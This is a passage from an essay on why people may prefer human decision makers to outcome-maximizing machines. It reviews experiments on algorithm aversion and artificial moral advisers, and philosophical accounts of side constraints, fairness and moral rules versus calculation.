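Bigman and Gray found the same with a missile strike on a suspected terrorist. In one version the missile killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders, and in the other it missed him and killed four children. People found the decision more acceptable when the result was good, whether an officer or a computer made it. They still preferred the officer, and the size of that preference did not differ significantly between the two versions.

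These experiments get closer to step 4 than the insurance studies do, because participants knew that the machine's decision had turned out well. But the human's decision turned out equally well, so someone could prefer the doctor without being willing to accept even one extra death to have a doctor decide.

People's ratings of agency and experience statistically accounted for much of the gap between machine and human. But someone who thinks a computer can't feel compassion may also expect it to decide by numbers alone, and Bigman and Gray described their computers as "statistics-based," so the ratings may partly reflect an expectation that machines maximize.

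Bigman and Gray also varied the described mind of a human decision maker, an officer deciding on a missile strike. Participants found it more acceptable for him to decide when he was described as having a high capacity for thought (3.27, against 2.71 for a low capacity) or for feeling (3.24 against 2.76). Mind therefore affects how people judge human decision makers as well as machines. But here too, participants may have assumed that an officer with little feeling would consider only the number of deaths.

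Making the computer seem more emotional did not make it significantly more acceptable to people as a decision maker. In one version, it spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions, and its average rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95. Bigman and Gray suggest that people may have found an emotional computer creepy, but 1.95 is also still a low rating.

The trained employee in Study 4 is harder for the theory about minds to explain. Training someone to maximize doesn't remove their capacity to think or feel, yet it made customers more likely to leave. Dietvorst and Bartels did not test the opposite case, an algorithm that lacks a mind but follows moral rules instead of maximizing.

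### Machines that give moral advice

An experiment on moral advice in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* comes close to that missing test. Myers and Everett (2025) showed people in Britain moral dilemmas, followed by recommendations from human experts or artificial advisers. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find a group of people hiding in a cellar unless someone smothers a crying baby. Some advisers recommended killing the baby for the greater good, and others said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

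The 1,008 participants in the first study trusted artificial advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, and they blamed people more for following the artificial advisers. They also trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or artificial, less than non-utilitarian ones once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice.

People trusted artificial advisers less than human ones even when both refused to kill on principle, so they don't distrust machines only because machines maximize. In a second study, with 1,030 participants, recommending killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in artificial ones. Myers and Everett suggest that people already expect machines to be utilitarian. Participants were indeed more surprised when an artificial adviser gave non-utilitarian advice.

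A defender of the maximization explanation could reply that a single principled answer doesn't convince people that a machine has principles. There is some evidence for this. Even when participants agreed with an artificial adviser, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice. They may have thought the artificial adviser would go back to maximizing, or that it was unreliable in general.

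The second study also included dilemmas in which doing the most good did not require harming anyone. In one, a man could give his savings to a charity that prevents malaria or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants had less trust in advisers who recommended the malaria charity, but this was because they disagreed with the advice. After Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, the loss of trust disappeared for charity but remained for killing. People seem to object more to a maximizer's willingness to harm than to maximizing in general.

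Some people respond well to a machine that gives utilitarian advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study that compared a warm chatbot with a competent one. When the stakes were high, participants credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency and capacity for emotion, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. On the theory about minds, this should make people more willing to let it decide, although they could credit a chatbot with a mind and still not want it in charge.

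### Who has the final say

A company or government can also use an algorithm without letting it make the final decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, studied how fair people find four ways of dividing the work:

- A human analyses each case and decides alone.
- A computer assesses each case, and a human always does a separate analysis before deciding.
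- A human has the final say but usually relies on the computer's assessment alone.
- A computer decides, and no human can overrule it.

The decisions concerned where to send police, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Participants thought the second procedure was the fairest and the last was the least fair. They cared little whether a human did all the work or a computer did most of it, as long as a human had the final say. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a similar choice in Jason's case, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

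People thought a human decision was fairer when a computer had also analysed the case, which is evidence against a general dislike of calculation. The results are compatible with an objection to maximizers, because a human with the final say can refuse to carry out a forbidden act. But people may also want a human to correct ordinary mistakes, which Leventhal considers part of a fair procedure. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained the fairness ratings, so some participants judged the procedures by their likely results.

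People don't always prefer humans to algorithms, even for important decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a survey in which students considered university admissions decisions fairer and less biased when made by an algorithm than by a committee. In another study they cite, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few local police were Black. An algorithm that treats everyone alike may seem fairer than a person who might be prejudiced. Other studies found no difference, or found that people preferred algorithms for simple tasks and humans for complex ones.

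### When the machine does better

Bigman and Gray ran one experiment in which a computer outperformed a doctor. They asked 201 people which of the two should decide about a patient's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. But 72% chose the computer when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

This is evidence against a strong version of step 4. Most people preferred a human when the results were equal but gave up that preference for 20 more good outcomes in every 100 cases. The other 28% still chose the doctor. Some may have thought a computer should never make such a decision, and others may have doubted that its success rate would apply to Jason.

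The advantage had much less influence when participants didn't have to choose between the doctor and the computer. In another version, 409 people each rated only one of them, described as having a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All of them read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher rate did not make either decision maker significantly more acceptable. The computer with a 95% success rate scored slightly lower than the doctor with 75% (2.63 against 2.94), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

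The contrast resembles what happened when Bartels's students first judged officials separately and then compared them on one page. People seem to give more weight to results when they can see what would be lost under each option. The two versions also asked different questions. Participants who rated one decision maker said whether it was appropriate for the doctor or the computer to decide, which is partly a question about authority. A gifted medical student might operate better than the average surgeon, but most people would still say that the student has no right to.

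The experiment also doesn't test forbidden acts. The doctor and the computer were both deciding whether to attempt the same operation, and neither had to lie or kill one person to save another. People who chose the computer only had to set aside the wish to have a human decide. The 72% who trusted it with Jason's operation might still object if it ran the clinic and chose Deceptive 95.

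## What could make the worse outcome the right choice?

Someone who chooses Honest 90 over Deceptive 95 accepts five more deaths. Other people's agreement can't justify that choice, so an objector needs a reason. Philosophers have offered different reasons depending on whether the objection is to a decision's means, its procedure or the deliberation behind it.

### Side constraints

One way to take rights seriously is to make the objective to minimize violations of them, giving more weight to the graver ones. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued that it includes rights in the wrong way. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is about to kill people and burn part of a town. An official could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows is innocent. That would violate one man's rights and protect those of many others, so a utilitarian of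 rights would do it.

Nozick treats rights as side constraints instead. A side constraint removes acts from the list before anyone compares their scores. In the notation used earlier for the maximizer's rule, a decision maker who pursues a goal within constraints will:

choose the act a in A_C with the highest E( V(o) | a )

where A_C contains only the acts in A that break no constraint. Punishing the innocent man isn't in A_C, so it doesn't matter how many people it would protect. At the clinic, a constraint against deceiving patients removes both deceptive plans and leaves Honest 90.

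Nozick bases side constraints on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. We may do anything to a tool to get the best use out of it, within limits that protect other people, but we may not use a person for others' purposes without her consent. He adds that you are using someone as a means if she would refuse to deal with you knowing what you were using her for, even if she gains from the deal. This describes the deceived patient well, although Nozick's political theory is mainly about physical aggression, not lies.

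Nozick also appeals to what philosophers call the separateness of persons. People often accept some pain for their own larger benefit, as when they visit the dentist to avoid worse pain later. A utilitarian may think that a society can likewise harm one member to benefit others more. Nozick replies that a society is not a bigger person who feels both the harm and the benefit. If the official punishes the innocent man, other people gain, but the man gets nothing that makes up for his suffering, and his is the only life he has.

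But the five patients who die under Honest 90 are separate people too. Each has only one life, and telling another patient the truth does not compensate them for losing it. Nozick could answer that the clinic would use a patient by deceiving them, whereas by being honest it would only fail to save the five. On his view, rights forbid people to do certain things to others but do not generally entitle anyone to help. He can't give that answer when both options violate rights.

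### The paradox of deontology

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) describes a case in which an agent can stop five others from each harming a different innocent person only by doing the same harm to a sixth. Nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. For example, a doctor might be able to prevent five colleagues from each telling a patient a serious lie only by telling an equally serious lie to a patient of her own. A side constraint against lying forbids her lie, so five patients are deceived instead of one. Anyone who defends the constraint has to explain why, if such lies are so bad, she shouldn't tell one to prevent five.

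This is the paradox of deontology, and pointing out how bad lies are does not solve it. As Scheffler argues, any bad feature of the doctor's lie is also a feature of the other five lies. If the lie is bad because of what happens to the patient, the same thing will happen to five patients. If it is bad because a doctor does wrong, five doctors will do wrong, and if it is bad because it damages a relationship of trust, five relationships will suffer. The separateness of persons doesn't help either, because all six patients are separate people and none of them gets compensation.

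Scheffler thinks the puzzle comes from *maximizing rationality*, the idea that if a goal is worth achieving and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option. This idea is much more ordinary than consequentialism, which a deontologist might suspect the puzzle assumes. An egoist who pursues only his own advantage accepts maximizing rationality as readily as a utilitarian does. It makes constraints look odd because deontologists think it would be better if nobody broke them, but sometimes forbid the act that would lead to the fewest breaches.

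The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to remove the puzzle by arguing that "a better state of affairs" has a clear meaning when we are free to act out of benevolence, but not when we use it to describe an unjust act together with its results. On her view, a deontologist never has to admit to preferring a worse state of affairs. Scheffler replies that people who face a moral dilemma naturally think that violating someone's rights would have better results. He also points out that the puzzle can be stated without the phrase, since the doctor's refusal leads to more lies whether or not anyone calls that a worse state of affairs.

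### Different aims for different people

Deontologists can also deny that everyone shares the aim of reducing lies. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* illustrates this with parents. If everyone shared the aim of increasing the care that parents give, a father should neglect his own children whenever this would lead other parents to give more care. Most people think instead that each parent has the aim of looking after their own children. Similarly, each doctor might have the aim of not lying, rather than sharing with all doctors the aim of minimizing lies.

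Scheffler doubts that this works for constraints against harm. Deontologists hold that a person should not harm others even when doing so would be in his interest. To explain this, they need the harm to be bad from some standpoint other than his own. But if the badness of the harm is his reason not to do it, he seems to have a stronger reason to prevent five such harms. Egoists avoid the problem because they don't appeal to any standpoint beyond the person's own.

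This objection is weaker against duties to particular people. A father's duty to his daughter doesn't seem to come from a general wish for more parental care in the world. Scheffler concedes that he has not examined separate justifications for promises and special relationships, and he includes patients among the people we are usually thought to owe special duties. A doctor's duty of honesty to her own patient could therefore survive his argument. This helps the clinic's director less, because the five people who die under the honest plan are also her patients, and she has a duty to treat them as well as a duty not to deceive anyone.

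Another attempt starts from Scheffler's own view that people have permission to give their projects and relationships more weight than an impartial observer would, so they don't always have to produce the best outcome. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept side constraints. If a person may decline to sacrifice herself for the greater good, others should not be free to force her to. This is a good reason to object to a doctor who overrides one patient's choice in order to improve everybody's health. But in Scheffler's case the five other victims have the same permission, and their attackers will override it too.

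### Inviolability

The philosopher Frances Kamm bases her reply on people's status rather than on the number of violations. *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (Kamm, 1992) connects restrictions on harming people with the idea that a person is an end in itself. In *Intricate Ethics*, she imagines moral principles that allow someone to violate the rights of a bystander, Joe, to prevent similar violations of Jim's and Susan's rights. Kamm argues that all three have a lower status under those principles, including the two who benefit, because others may use any of them in this way.

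On this view, a person's status depends on what morality permits others to do to them, not on what others actually do. If five doctors lie to five patients, they wrong those patients but don't make it permissible to lie to them. The patients are still inviolable in Kamm's sense, so the first doctor wouldn't preserve any more inviolability by telling one lie to prevent five. The reply therefore avoids the problem that defeated the appeals to badness.

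However, being safe from sacrifice may not be the only thing that gives people a high status. Jim and Susan might say that a morality that forbids their rescue doesn't take them seriously enough. *The Coptown Case* (2015) denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted in a utilitarian calculation, but *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends Kamm's approach against the philosopher Michael Otsuka. The argument also doesn't show that we are inviolable, only that it would be flattering if we were.

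A consequentialist can put the case for the five more strongly. Suppose the six potential victims know that one of them will be harmed if the first agent acts and the other five if the agent refuses, but don't know who the one is. Each then has a 1 in 6 chance of being harmed if the agent acts and a 5 in 6 chance if the agent refuses, so all six have good reason to want the agent to act. Nozick would presumably answer that they haven't agreed to anything, and that a guess about what people would accept isn't consent. This is a strong answer on behalf of the one person about to be harmed, but it would be harder to give to the other five.

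Consequentialists can also approve of the doctor who refuses to lie. McNaughton and Rawling describe *rule consequentialism*, which says that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule in the set whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. People must be able to learn these rules and be willing to follow them, so the set will probably include a simple rule against killing the innocent, and presumably one against serious lies. Under this theory, people may not break such a rule to increase overall obedience to it. A complicated rule with exceptions would be harder to follow and might weaken people's useful reluctance to do harm.

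This gives the doctor her constraint without the paradox, but the patient may not like the explanation. On this account, the doctor should be honest because a general rule of honesty does good, not because she owes it to this patient in particular. Scheffler accepts that constraints have wide intuitive appeal and that there may be more to rationality than maximizing. He has not found an explanation of constraints that satisfies him, but he does not claim that they are indefensible.

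### How much is enough to break a rule?

Many deontologists accept that violating a constraint can be permissible when enough is at stake. Philosophers call this threshold deontology, and it fits the survey evidence that most people's moral rules are strong but not absolute. Scheffler sketches the range of positions, with some deliberate exaggeration, by considering when each would allow one violation to prevent others.

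| Position | To prevent 3 similar violations | To prevent 20 | To prevent genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less strict deontologist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter deontologist | No | No | Yes |
| Absolutist | No | No | No |

True absolutists are probably rare. Scheffler points out that an absolutist would have to refuse to torture one child even if it were the only way to save everyone else in the world from being tortured to death. Refusing when the torture would make everyone else happy isn't enough to qualify. Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether one may break a constraint to avert "catastrophic moral horror."

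Some philosophers distinguish between infringing a right and violating it. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* defines *infringing* a right as crossing the boundary it protects without permission, and *violating* a right as infringing it without a conclusive justification. Lightly striking a man infringes his right over his own body, but if the blow is necessary and sufficient to save millions of lives, it may not violate that right. The distinction lets a deontologist say that the man still had the right even if the blow was justified, but it doesn't specify how many lives must be at stake to justify infringing it.

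Critics object that any number would be arbitrary. Suppose that deceiving a patient becomes permissible when it saves at least 20 lives. If 19 people are in danger, the clinic must tell the truth and let them die, but if a twentieth falls ill, it may lie and save them all. The lie is the same for the patient in either case, so critics ask why the twentieth life should make so much more difference than the nineteenth.

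One answer is that the threshold is vague, just as children differ from adults even though no particular day turns a child into an adult. This deals with the complaint about precision, but it doesn't explain why numbers should matter at all. If the patient is not there to be used for other people's benefit, it is unclear why using her becomes acceptable once enough people would benefit.

Ross's view explains the threshold better. He holds that the duty not to lie and the duty to do good are both real, and that we have to weigh them against each other in each case. The threshold is then the point where the lives at stake outweigh the lie, and it is lower for a minor lie than for a cruel one. This threshold is no more arbitrary than the exchange rate between lives and dollars that a maximizer needs if its objective includes both. Ross's view still differs from a utilitarianism of rights, because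 it lets the doctor give her own lie more weight than a colleague's.

The drawback of this explanation is that people are no longer inviolable. Nozick compares an overridable constraint to borrowing a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is above a certain amount. You can't do whatever you like with the tool, but it remains a tool. Deontologists who accept thresholds still face Scheffler's question below the threshold, where they forbid telling one lie to prevent three.

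At the clinic, most people who weigh lying against saving lives would presumably accept Deceptive 95. Someone would have reason to reject it only if the lie were very serious or the constraint against lying were nearly absolute.

### Three kinds of fair procedure

John Rawls, whose veil of ignorance Thibaut and Walker used in their experiments, distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. The kinds differ in whether a fair result can be defined independently of the procedure, and in whether the procedure is sure to produce one.

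| Kind | Is there a separate standard? | Does the procedure always meet it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | The person who cuts a cake takes the last slice |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Does not apply | A fair bet |

When people divide a cake, the right result is an equal slice for everyone. If the person who cuts it takes the last slice, he will cut equal slices to avoid being left with a small one. In a trial, the right result is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but even a careful court will sometimes get this wrong. A fair bet has no right result apart from the bet itself. If the players join in freely and nobody cheats, whatever each of them ends up with is fair. But they have to actually place the bet, and nobody may take another person's money just because he could have won it.

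A maximizer judges every procedure by a separate standard, its expected score. Rawls took a similar view of criminal trials. In *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021) class him and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin as instrumentalists about trials, because both thought fair legal procedures are those that tend to reach the correct result. Dworkin held that a person whom a court mistakenly deprives of a legal right suffers a "moral harm," and that procedures matter because they guard against it.

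On the opposing view, which Meyerson and colleagues call *dignitarian*, a hearing is valuable in itself. A court that refuses to hear the accused wrongs him, even if his guilt is certain, because it fails to treat him as someone who can reason and explain himself. Meyerson and colleagues quote an English judge who remarked in 1723 that even God did not condemn Adam before calling on him to defend himself. An all-knowing judge has nothing to learn from a hearing, so Adam's must have had some other point. They prefer a *relational* account, which also stresses how official treatment affects people's self-respect and social standing.

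Besides taking time, a fair procedure can make decisions less accurate. Ehrenberg, in *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, argues that fairness sometimes requires an institution to ignore relevant information. For example, a defendant's criminal record may make his guilt somewhat more likely, but many people would think it unfair to convict him partly because of it. A court that aimed only to maximize correct verdicts would use the record whenever that reduced mistakes. Anyone who wants to exclude it must accept some wrong verdicts that the court could have avoided.

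Consequentialists can justify much of what people want from a procedure, because hearings produce information and make people more willing to accept decisions, and disrespectful treatment hurts. They can't justify a hearing that teaches the judge nothing, gives the defendant no satisfaction and has no effect on anyone else. This isn't obviously a defect in consequentialism. If the judge could spend the hour preventing a wrongful conviction in another case, dignitarians, who think defendants are owed a hearing whatever its effects, would need to explain why this hearing should come first.

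### One dose and two children

Amartya Sen's example of Dr Chang lets us calculate how much a fair procedure can worsen the expected outcome. Dr Chang has one dose of a medicine and two sick children to treat. The dose has a 91% chance of curing the first child and a 90% chance of curing the second. Suppose a child who isn't cured dies. Giving the dose to the first child would save the most lives on average, but Dr Chang may think it fairer to toss a coin.

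The expected number of lives saved is:

- giving the dose to the first child: 0.91
- tossing a fair coin: 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.905

Flipping the coin therefore lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.005, which is one additional death for every 200 pairs of children. It also reduces the first child's chance of survival from 91% to 45.5% and raises the second child's from zero to 45%.

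If the two children's chances of a cure are p and q, with p the larger, tossing a fair coin instead of treating the child with the better chance lowers the overall chance of a cure by (p − q) / 2. This loss is large when the medicine works much better for one child.

| Chances of a cure | Cost of a coin toss in expected lives | Pairs of children per additional death |
|---|---|---|
| 91% and 90% | 0.005 | 200 |
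| 91% and 80% | 0.055 | About 18 |
| 91% and 50% | 0.205 | About 5 |

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness explains what Dr Chang would gain by accepting the worse outcome. Broome distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because it is owed to them, from other reasons, such as the total benefit. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, giving it to one satisfies that person's claim completely and the other's not at all. A lottery at least gives each a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself.

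If the children's claims to the medicine come from their need for it, the claims are equal, since both will die without it. The one-point difference in the chance of a cure is a reason to choose the first child, but it doesn't mean she is owed more. Even if the difference gave her a slightly stronger claim, giving her the medicine without allowing the other child any chance of getting it would be disproportionate. So the lottery is fairer, but Broome thinks other reasons can outweigh fairness, and his theory doesn't specify how much weight fairness should have against lives.

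In Rawls's terms, Dr Chang has to decide whether there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure. If the decision depends only on the two children's claims, there is no such standard, and whichever child wins the coin toss receives the medicine fairly. A maximizer thinks the right result is for the medicine to go to the child with the higher chance of a cure, and a coin toss will give it to the other child half the time.

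Consequentialists have a strong reply. Suppose the children didn't know which of them had the better odds. If Dr Chang always treats the child with the higher chance of a cure, each has a 45.5% chance of survival (half of 91%), compared with 45.25% if he tosses a coin. Both children would do slightly better under the maximizing rule. Someone might add that chance already determined which child would respond better to the medicine, so a second lottery is unnecessary.

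Nature's lottery may be biased. Perhaps the second child has a lower chance of a cure because she is poor and badly fed. A rule that always favours the child with better odds would then keep giving the medicine to healthier and richer children. Dr Chang also knows which child has the better odds. Under his rule the second child has no chance of getting the medicine, so he can't tell her that her chance is equal.

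At odds of 91% and 90%, the coin toss seems defensible. It lowers the expected number of survivors only slightly, and perhaps not at all, since a doctor's estimates are seldom accurate to one percentage point. At 91% and 50% it would be very hard to defend, because roughly one more child would die for every five pairs. Fairness can therefore make a slightly worse outcome the right choice, but not a much worse one. A consequentialist might say the same after counting unfairness as one of the bad things in an outcome, as Broome is inclined to do.

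### One thought too many

In Bernard Williams's best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Everyone agrees he may save her. Some moral philosophers would want him to justify the choice, for example by reasoning that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams thought a man who reasoned this way would have "one thought too many." His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife.

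The man saves his wife in either case, so the complaint can't be about the outcome or the means. The complaint applies to deontologists as much as to consequentialists, since a husband who checks that his act breaks no moral rule is hardly more loving than one who checks that it maximizes welfare. The example supports the view that some calculations are objectionable even when they reach the right answer. It doesn't show that avoiding them is worth a life, because one person drowns whatever the man thinks.

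The best consequentialist answer comes from Peter Railton, as described by McNaughton and Rawling. Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* is committed to living in the way that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. People who think constantly about the general good may do less of it, since they make worse friends and spouses. So when a sophisticated consequentialist faces a hard decision, he should often think about his wife rather than about what is right. It may even be best for him to have a character that sometimes leads him to do what he knows is wrong, if any other character would have worse results overall.

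This is a good defence of consequentialism but not of a maximizer, because someone who decides by comparing expected scores can't follow Railton's advice without giving up that method. His answer concedes much of the complaint about deliberation. Some people will also feel that the extra thought has only moved into the background, since the sophisticated consequentialist loves his wife without calculating but remains ready to reconsider the kind of person he is if being that person turns out to do more harm than good.

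Williams's example also depends on marriage. The director of a clinic is not married to her patients, and if one of them were her husband, people would expect her to leave the decision to somebody else. Suppose she has only $1 million, which could save 5 patients with one disease at $200,000 each or 20 patients with another at $50,000 each. If she finds it distasteful to compare lives with money and spends everything on the first group, 15 more people die.

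When an official has to divide resources among strangers, refusing to calculate can do far more harm than the offense caused by calculating. A patient may still object if her own doctor is working out whether she is worth the price of her treatment. Hospitals can partly avoid this by deciding in advance which treatments to pay for, so that doctors don't have to make that judgment about each patient. Someone still has to make the comparison, but the patient can reasonably prefer that it be made for a whole group of cases, by someone who isn't responsible for her care at the time.

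## Are process-based judgements mistakes or useful rules?

Most reasons for accepting a worse outcome rest on the belief that some acts, such as deceiving a patient, are wrong in themselves. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who did much of the research on protected values, thinks it is a mistake to act on such beliefs when doing so leads to worse results. Other psychologists and philosophers defend the beliefs as useful, because people may get better results by following simple rules than by calculating. Both views could be right, since a rule that works well in most cases can still fail in some.

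### Good rules in the wrong places

Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, compares moral rules to the formula that schoolchildren learn for the area of a parallelogram, base times height. The formula works because one can rearrange a parallelogram into a rectangle. Children who never learned this also use the formula on shapes that only look similar, and get the wrong answer. Baron thinks that adults do the same with rules such as "Do no harm." His argument runs roughly like this:

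1. The best decision is the one with the best expected consequences for people's goals.
2. People learn simple moral rules that lead to good consequences in most cases.
3. They become attached to the rules and lose sight of their purpose, so they also apply them where the consequences are worse.
4. In those cases they are making a mistake, however sure they feel.

A rule like "Don't hurt people" may begin with a parent stopping a child who is beating up his little brother. The parent makes up the rule on the spot, with no time to work out the exceptions. People who cause harm by acting usually intend it more than people who let harm happen, so it usually makes sense to blame them more. Baron argues that people keep making this distinction even when the intentions are the same.

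Baron's main example is vaccination. He and Ilana Ritov asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill the child. Parents who only want their child to live should accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000, but most participants wanted a risk well below 9. Those who showed this reluctance accepted about 5 on average, so they would have rejected a vaccine that cut their child's risk of death by slightly less than half. The reluctance largely disappeared when Baron argued from the Golden Rule that people should consider what they would want others to do for them.

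Participants might have been thinking of consequences that the researchers had left out. Baron tested this in another study by asking people about the consequences as well as their choice. Only 39% of participants would vote for a 100% tax on petrol to reduce global warming. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought the tax would do more good than harm. Asked for their reasons, 85% of this group said the tax was unfair, 75% said it would harm some people, and 35% said it took away a choice that people should have. Nobody argued that it would set a dangerous precedent. These participants chose what they considered the worse outcome, for reasons that had much to do with process.

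### What the argument assumes

A deontologist would reject step 1. Baron defends it without appealing to moral intuitions, which he thinks come from overextended rules. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, Baron (1996) imagines a society that has never had a morality and is drawing up its first list of right and wrong acts. Its members can't appeal to a long-held belief that lying is wrong. Their only reasons are what they want for themselves and each other, so they will choose rules that satisfy those wants.

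This conclusion depends heavily on how Baron sets up the story. He removes every reason for a rule except its effect on people's goals, and then concludes that only such effects matter. He would answer that using existing moral views to justify moral rules is circular. But Ross, who thought that people's main moral convictions are knowledge, would see no reason to set that knowledge aside before starting the inquiry.

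The vaccination example is also unusually favourable to Baron. The same child faces the risk from the flu and the risk from the vaccine, so she gains from having the smaller one. In the clinic, the patient whom the staff deceive may gain nothing from the lie, and in the Transplant case the man whom the doctor kills loses his life. Baron appeals to altruism rather than self-interest in these cases, since someone who cared about everybody equally would choose the rule that helped the most people. Few patients are that altruistic, and those who aren't can reasonably say that they never agreed to the rule.

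Baron allows people's goals to include how something happens to them. For example, if most patients want doctors to let them die but not to kill them, a doctor who doesn't know a patient's wishes has reason to treat the two differently. On this view, if a patient hates being deceived, that is some reason not to deceive her, though other people's goals could outweigh it.

Steps 2 and 3 plausibly explain how people come to hold moral rules, but Baron concedes that this explanation still needs direct evidence. The experiments show that people follow some rules even when the results are worse. They don't show whether people do this because they have stretched a useful rule too far or because they have correctly recognized that some acts are wrong.

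### Unfamiliar cases

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions shaped by evolution, culture and personal experience. They are quick and usually reliable in the kinds of situation that shaped them. In an unfamiliar situation, Greene argues, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to give the right answer, so people should rely more on conscious reasoning, which is the manual mode. He thinks such reasoning tends to support consequentialism.

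Greene and his colleagues had earlier used the footbridge dilemma to test what triggers these reactions. In the dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone drops a large man in front of it. About 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the bridge by hand, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. The man dies and the five live in both versions. Most people would agree on reflection that it makes little moral difference whether the killer uses his own muscles, so their intuitions seem to respond to something morally irrelevant.

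The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) replied that Greene's argument depends less on psychology than on another moral intuition, that it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses muscular force. The experiment also doesn't show which reaction is mistaken. The participants who objected to pushing may have been too squeamish, or those who approved of the trapdoor may have accepted killing too easily because it happened at a distance.

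Consequences are also hard to calculate in unfamiliar situations, because nobody has much experience of them. In any case, Greene's argument does little to discredit an objection to the clinic's lie, because people have always lied for supposedly good reasons and have had plenty of time to learn how it turns out.

### A standard is not a method

A consequentialist can accept all of Baron's argument and still tell people to follow rules, because most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure. R. Eugene Bales used this distinction in 1971 to answer the objection that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of every act. He replied that a theory can be correct without supplying a practical way to identify the right act in advance. Baron similarly distinguishes normative standards for evaluating decisions from prescriptive rules for making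 them.

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which describes two levels of moral thinking. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "Do not lie," and feel guilty when they break one. At the *critical* level, they work out which principles are worth having and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, perfect reasoning and no selfish bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level. Humans cannot, because they lack time and information and easily deceive themselves. As Baron reports, Hare worried about people who think that most extramarital affairs do harm but convince themselves that their own is for the best.

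Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, accepts that aiming directly at the best outcome can fail, and that following a rule such as "Don't kill non-combatants" may be better. He explains why in a blog post, *Moral rules* (2011). Someone who concludes that an act of terrorism would serve the greater good should consider how many past terrorists concluded the same and were wrong. They felt just as certain, so feeling certain doesn't protect against making the same mistake. A careful consequentialist who takes this into account may decide that obeying the rule has the better expected results.

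But a person who reasons in this way believes that following the rule is best for everyone, and Baron points out that his participants don't believe this. In several studies, they said that an option other than the one they preferred would have the best consequences, all things considered. Hare's answer is that a principle works best when people feel bound by it without remembering what it is for. That could explain the participants' convictions, but it makes those convictions useful only in the way a good habit is. They may still lead to the wrong choice in a particular case.

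### When calculation does worse

In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), Bennis, Medin and Bartels argued that it isn't clear that calculating produces the best outcomes, except in the few cases where people can predict consequences unambiguously.

Their main criticism concerns what they call *closed-world assumptions*, which are decisions about what information is relevant. A researcher who asks about a vaccine stipulates two death rates and treats nothing else as relevant. A participant may also consider what she knows about official figures, drug companies and her own child. If she then rejects the vaccine, she may be answering a different question from the one the researcher asked. Calculation also looks better in such an experiment than it would in real life, where nobody supplies the right numbers.

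In their reply to critics, *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, Bennis and colleagues accept that calculations are always incomplete and compare this to estimating a population from a sample. A small sample can give a good estimate, but only if it is unbiased, and people's estimates of costs and benefits are often biased. The clinic's director, for example, might notice every benefit of a plan she had thought of herself. Moral rules, by contrast, may reflect costs and benefits that people have learned about through evolution, culture and experience, and that nobody could now list.

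Max Bazerman and Greene replied in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010) that these conclusions could be dangerous, and that people should respond to a bad calculation by doing a better one. They said a good analysis can include fairness, precedents and even moral rules, and they saw no evidence that following rules generally leads to better outcomes than careful analysis. Bennis and colleagues responded that there is no evidence that careful analysis generally leads to better outcomes than rules, either. They added that if analysts can bring in fairness or precedent after the fact, they can make any choice look like the result of a calculation. This is a fair objection to using cost-benefit analysis to explain what people do, but a much weaker objection to using it to give advice, since the clinic's director can list the likely damage to trust before she decides.

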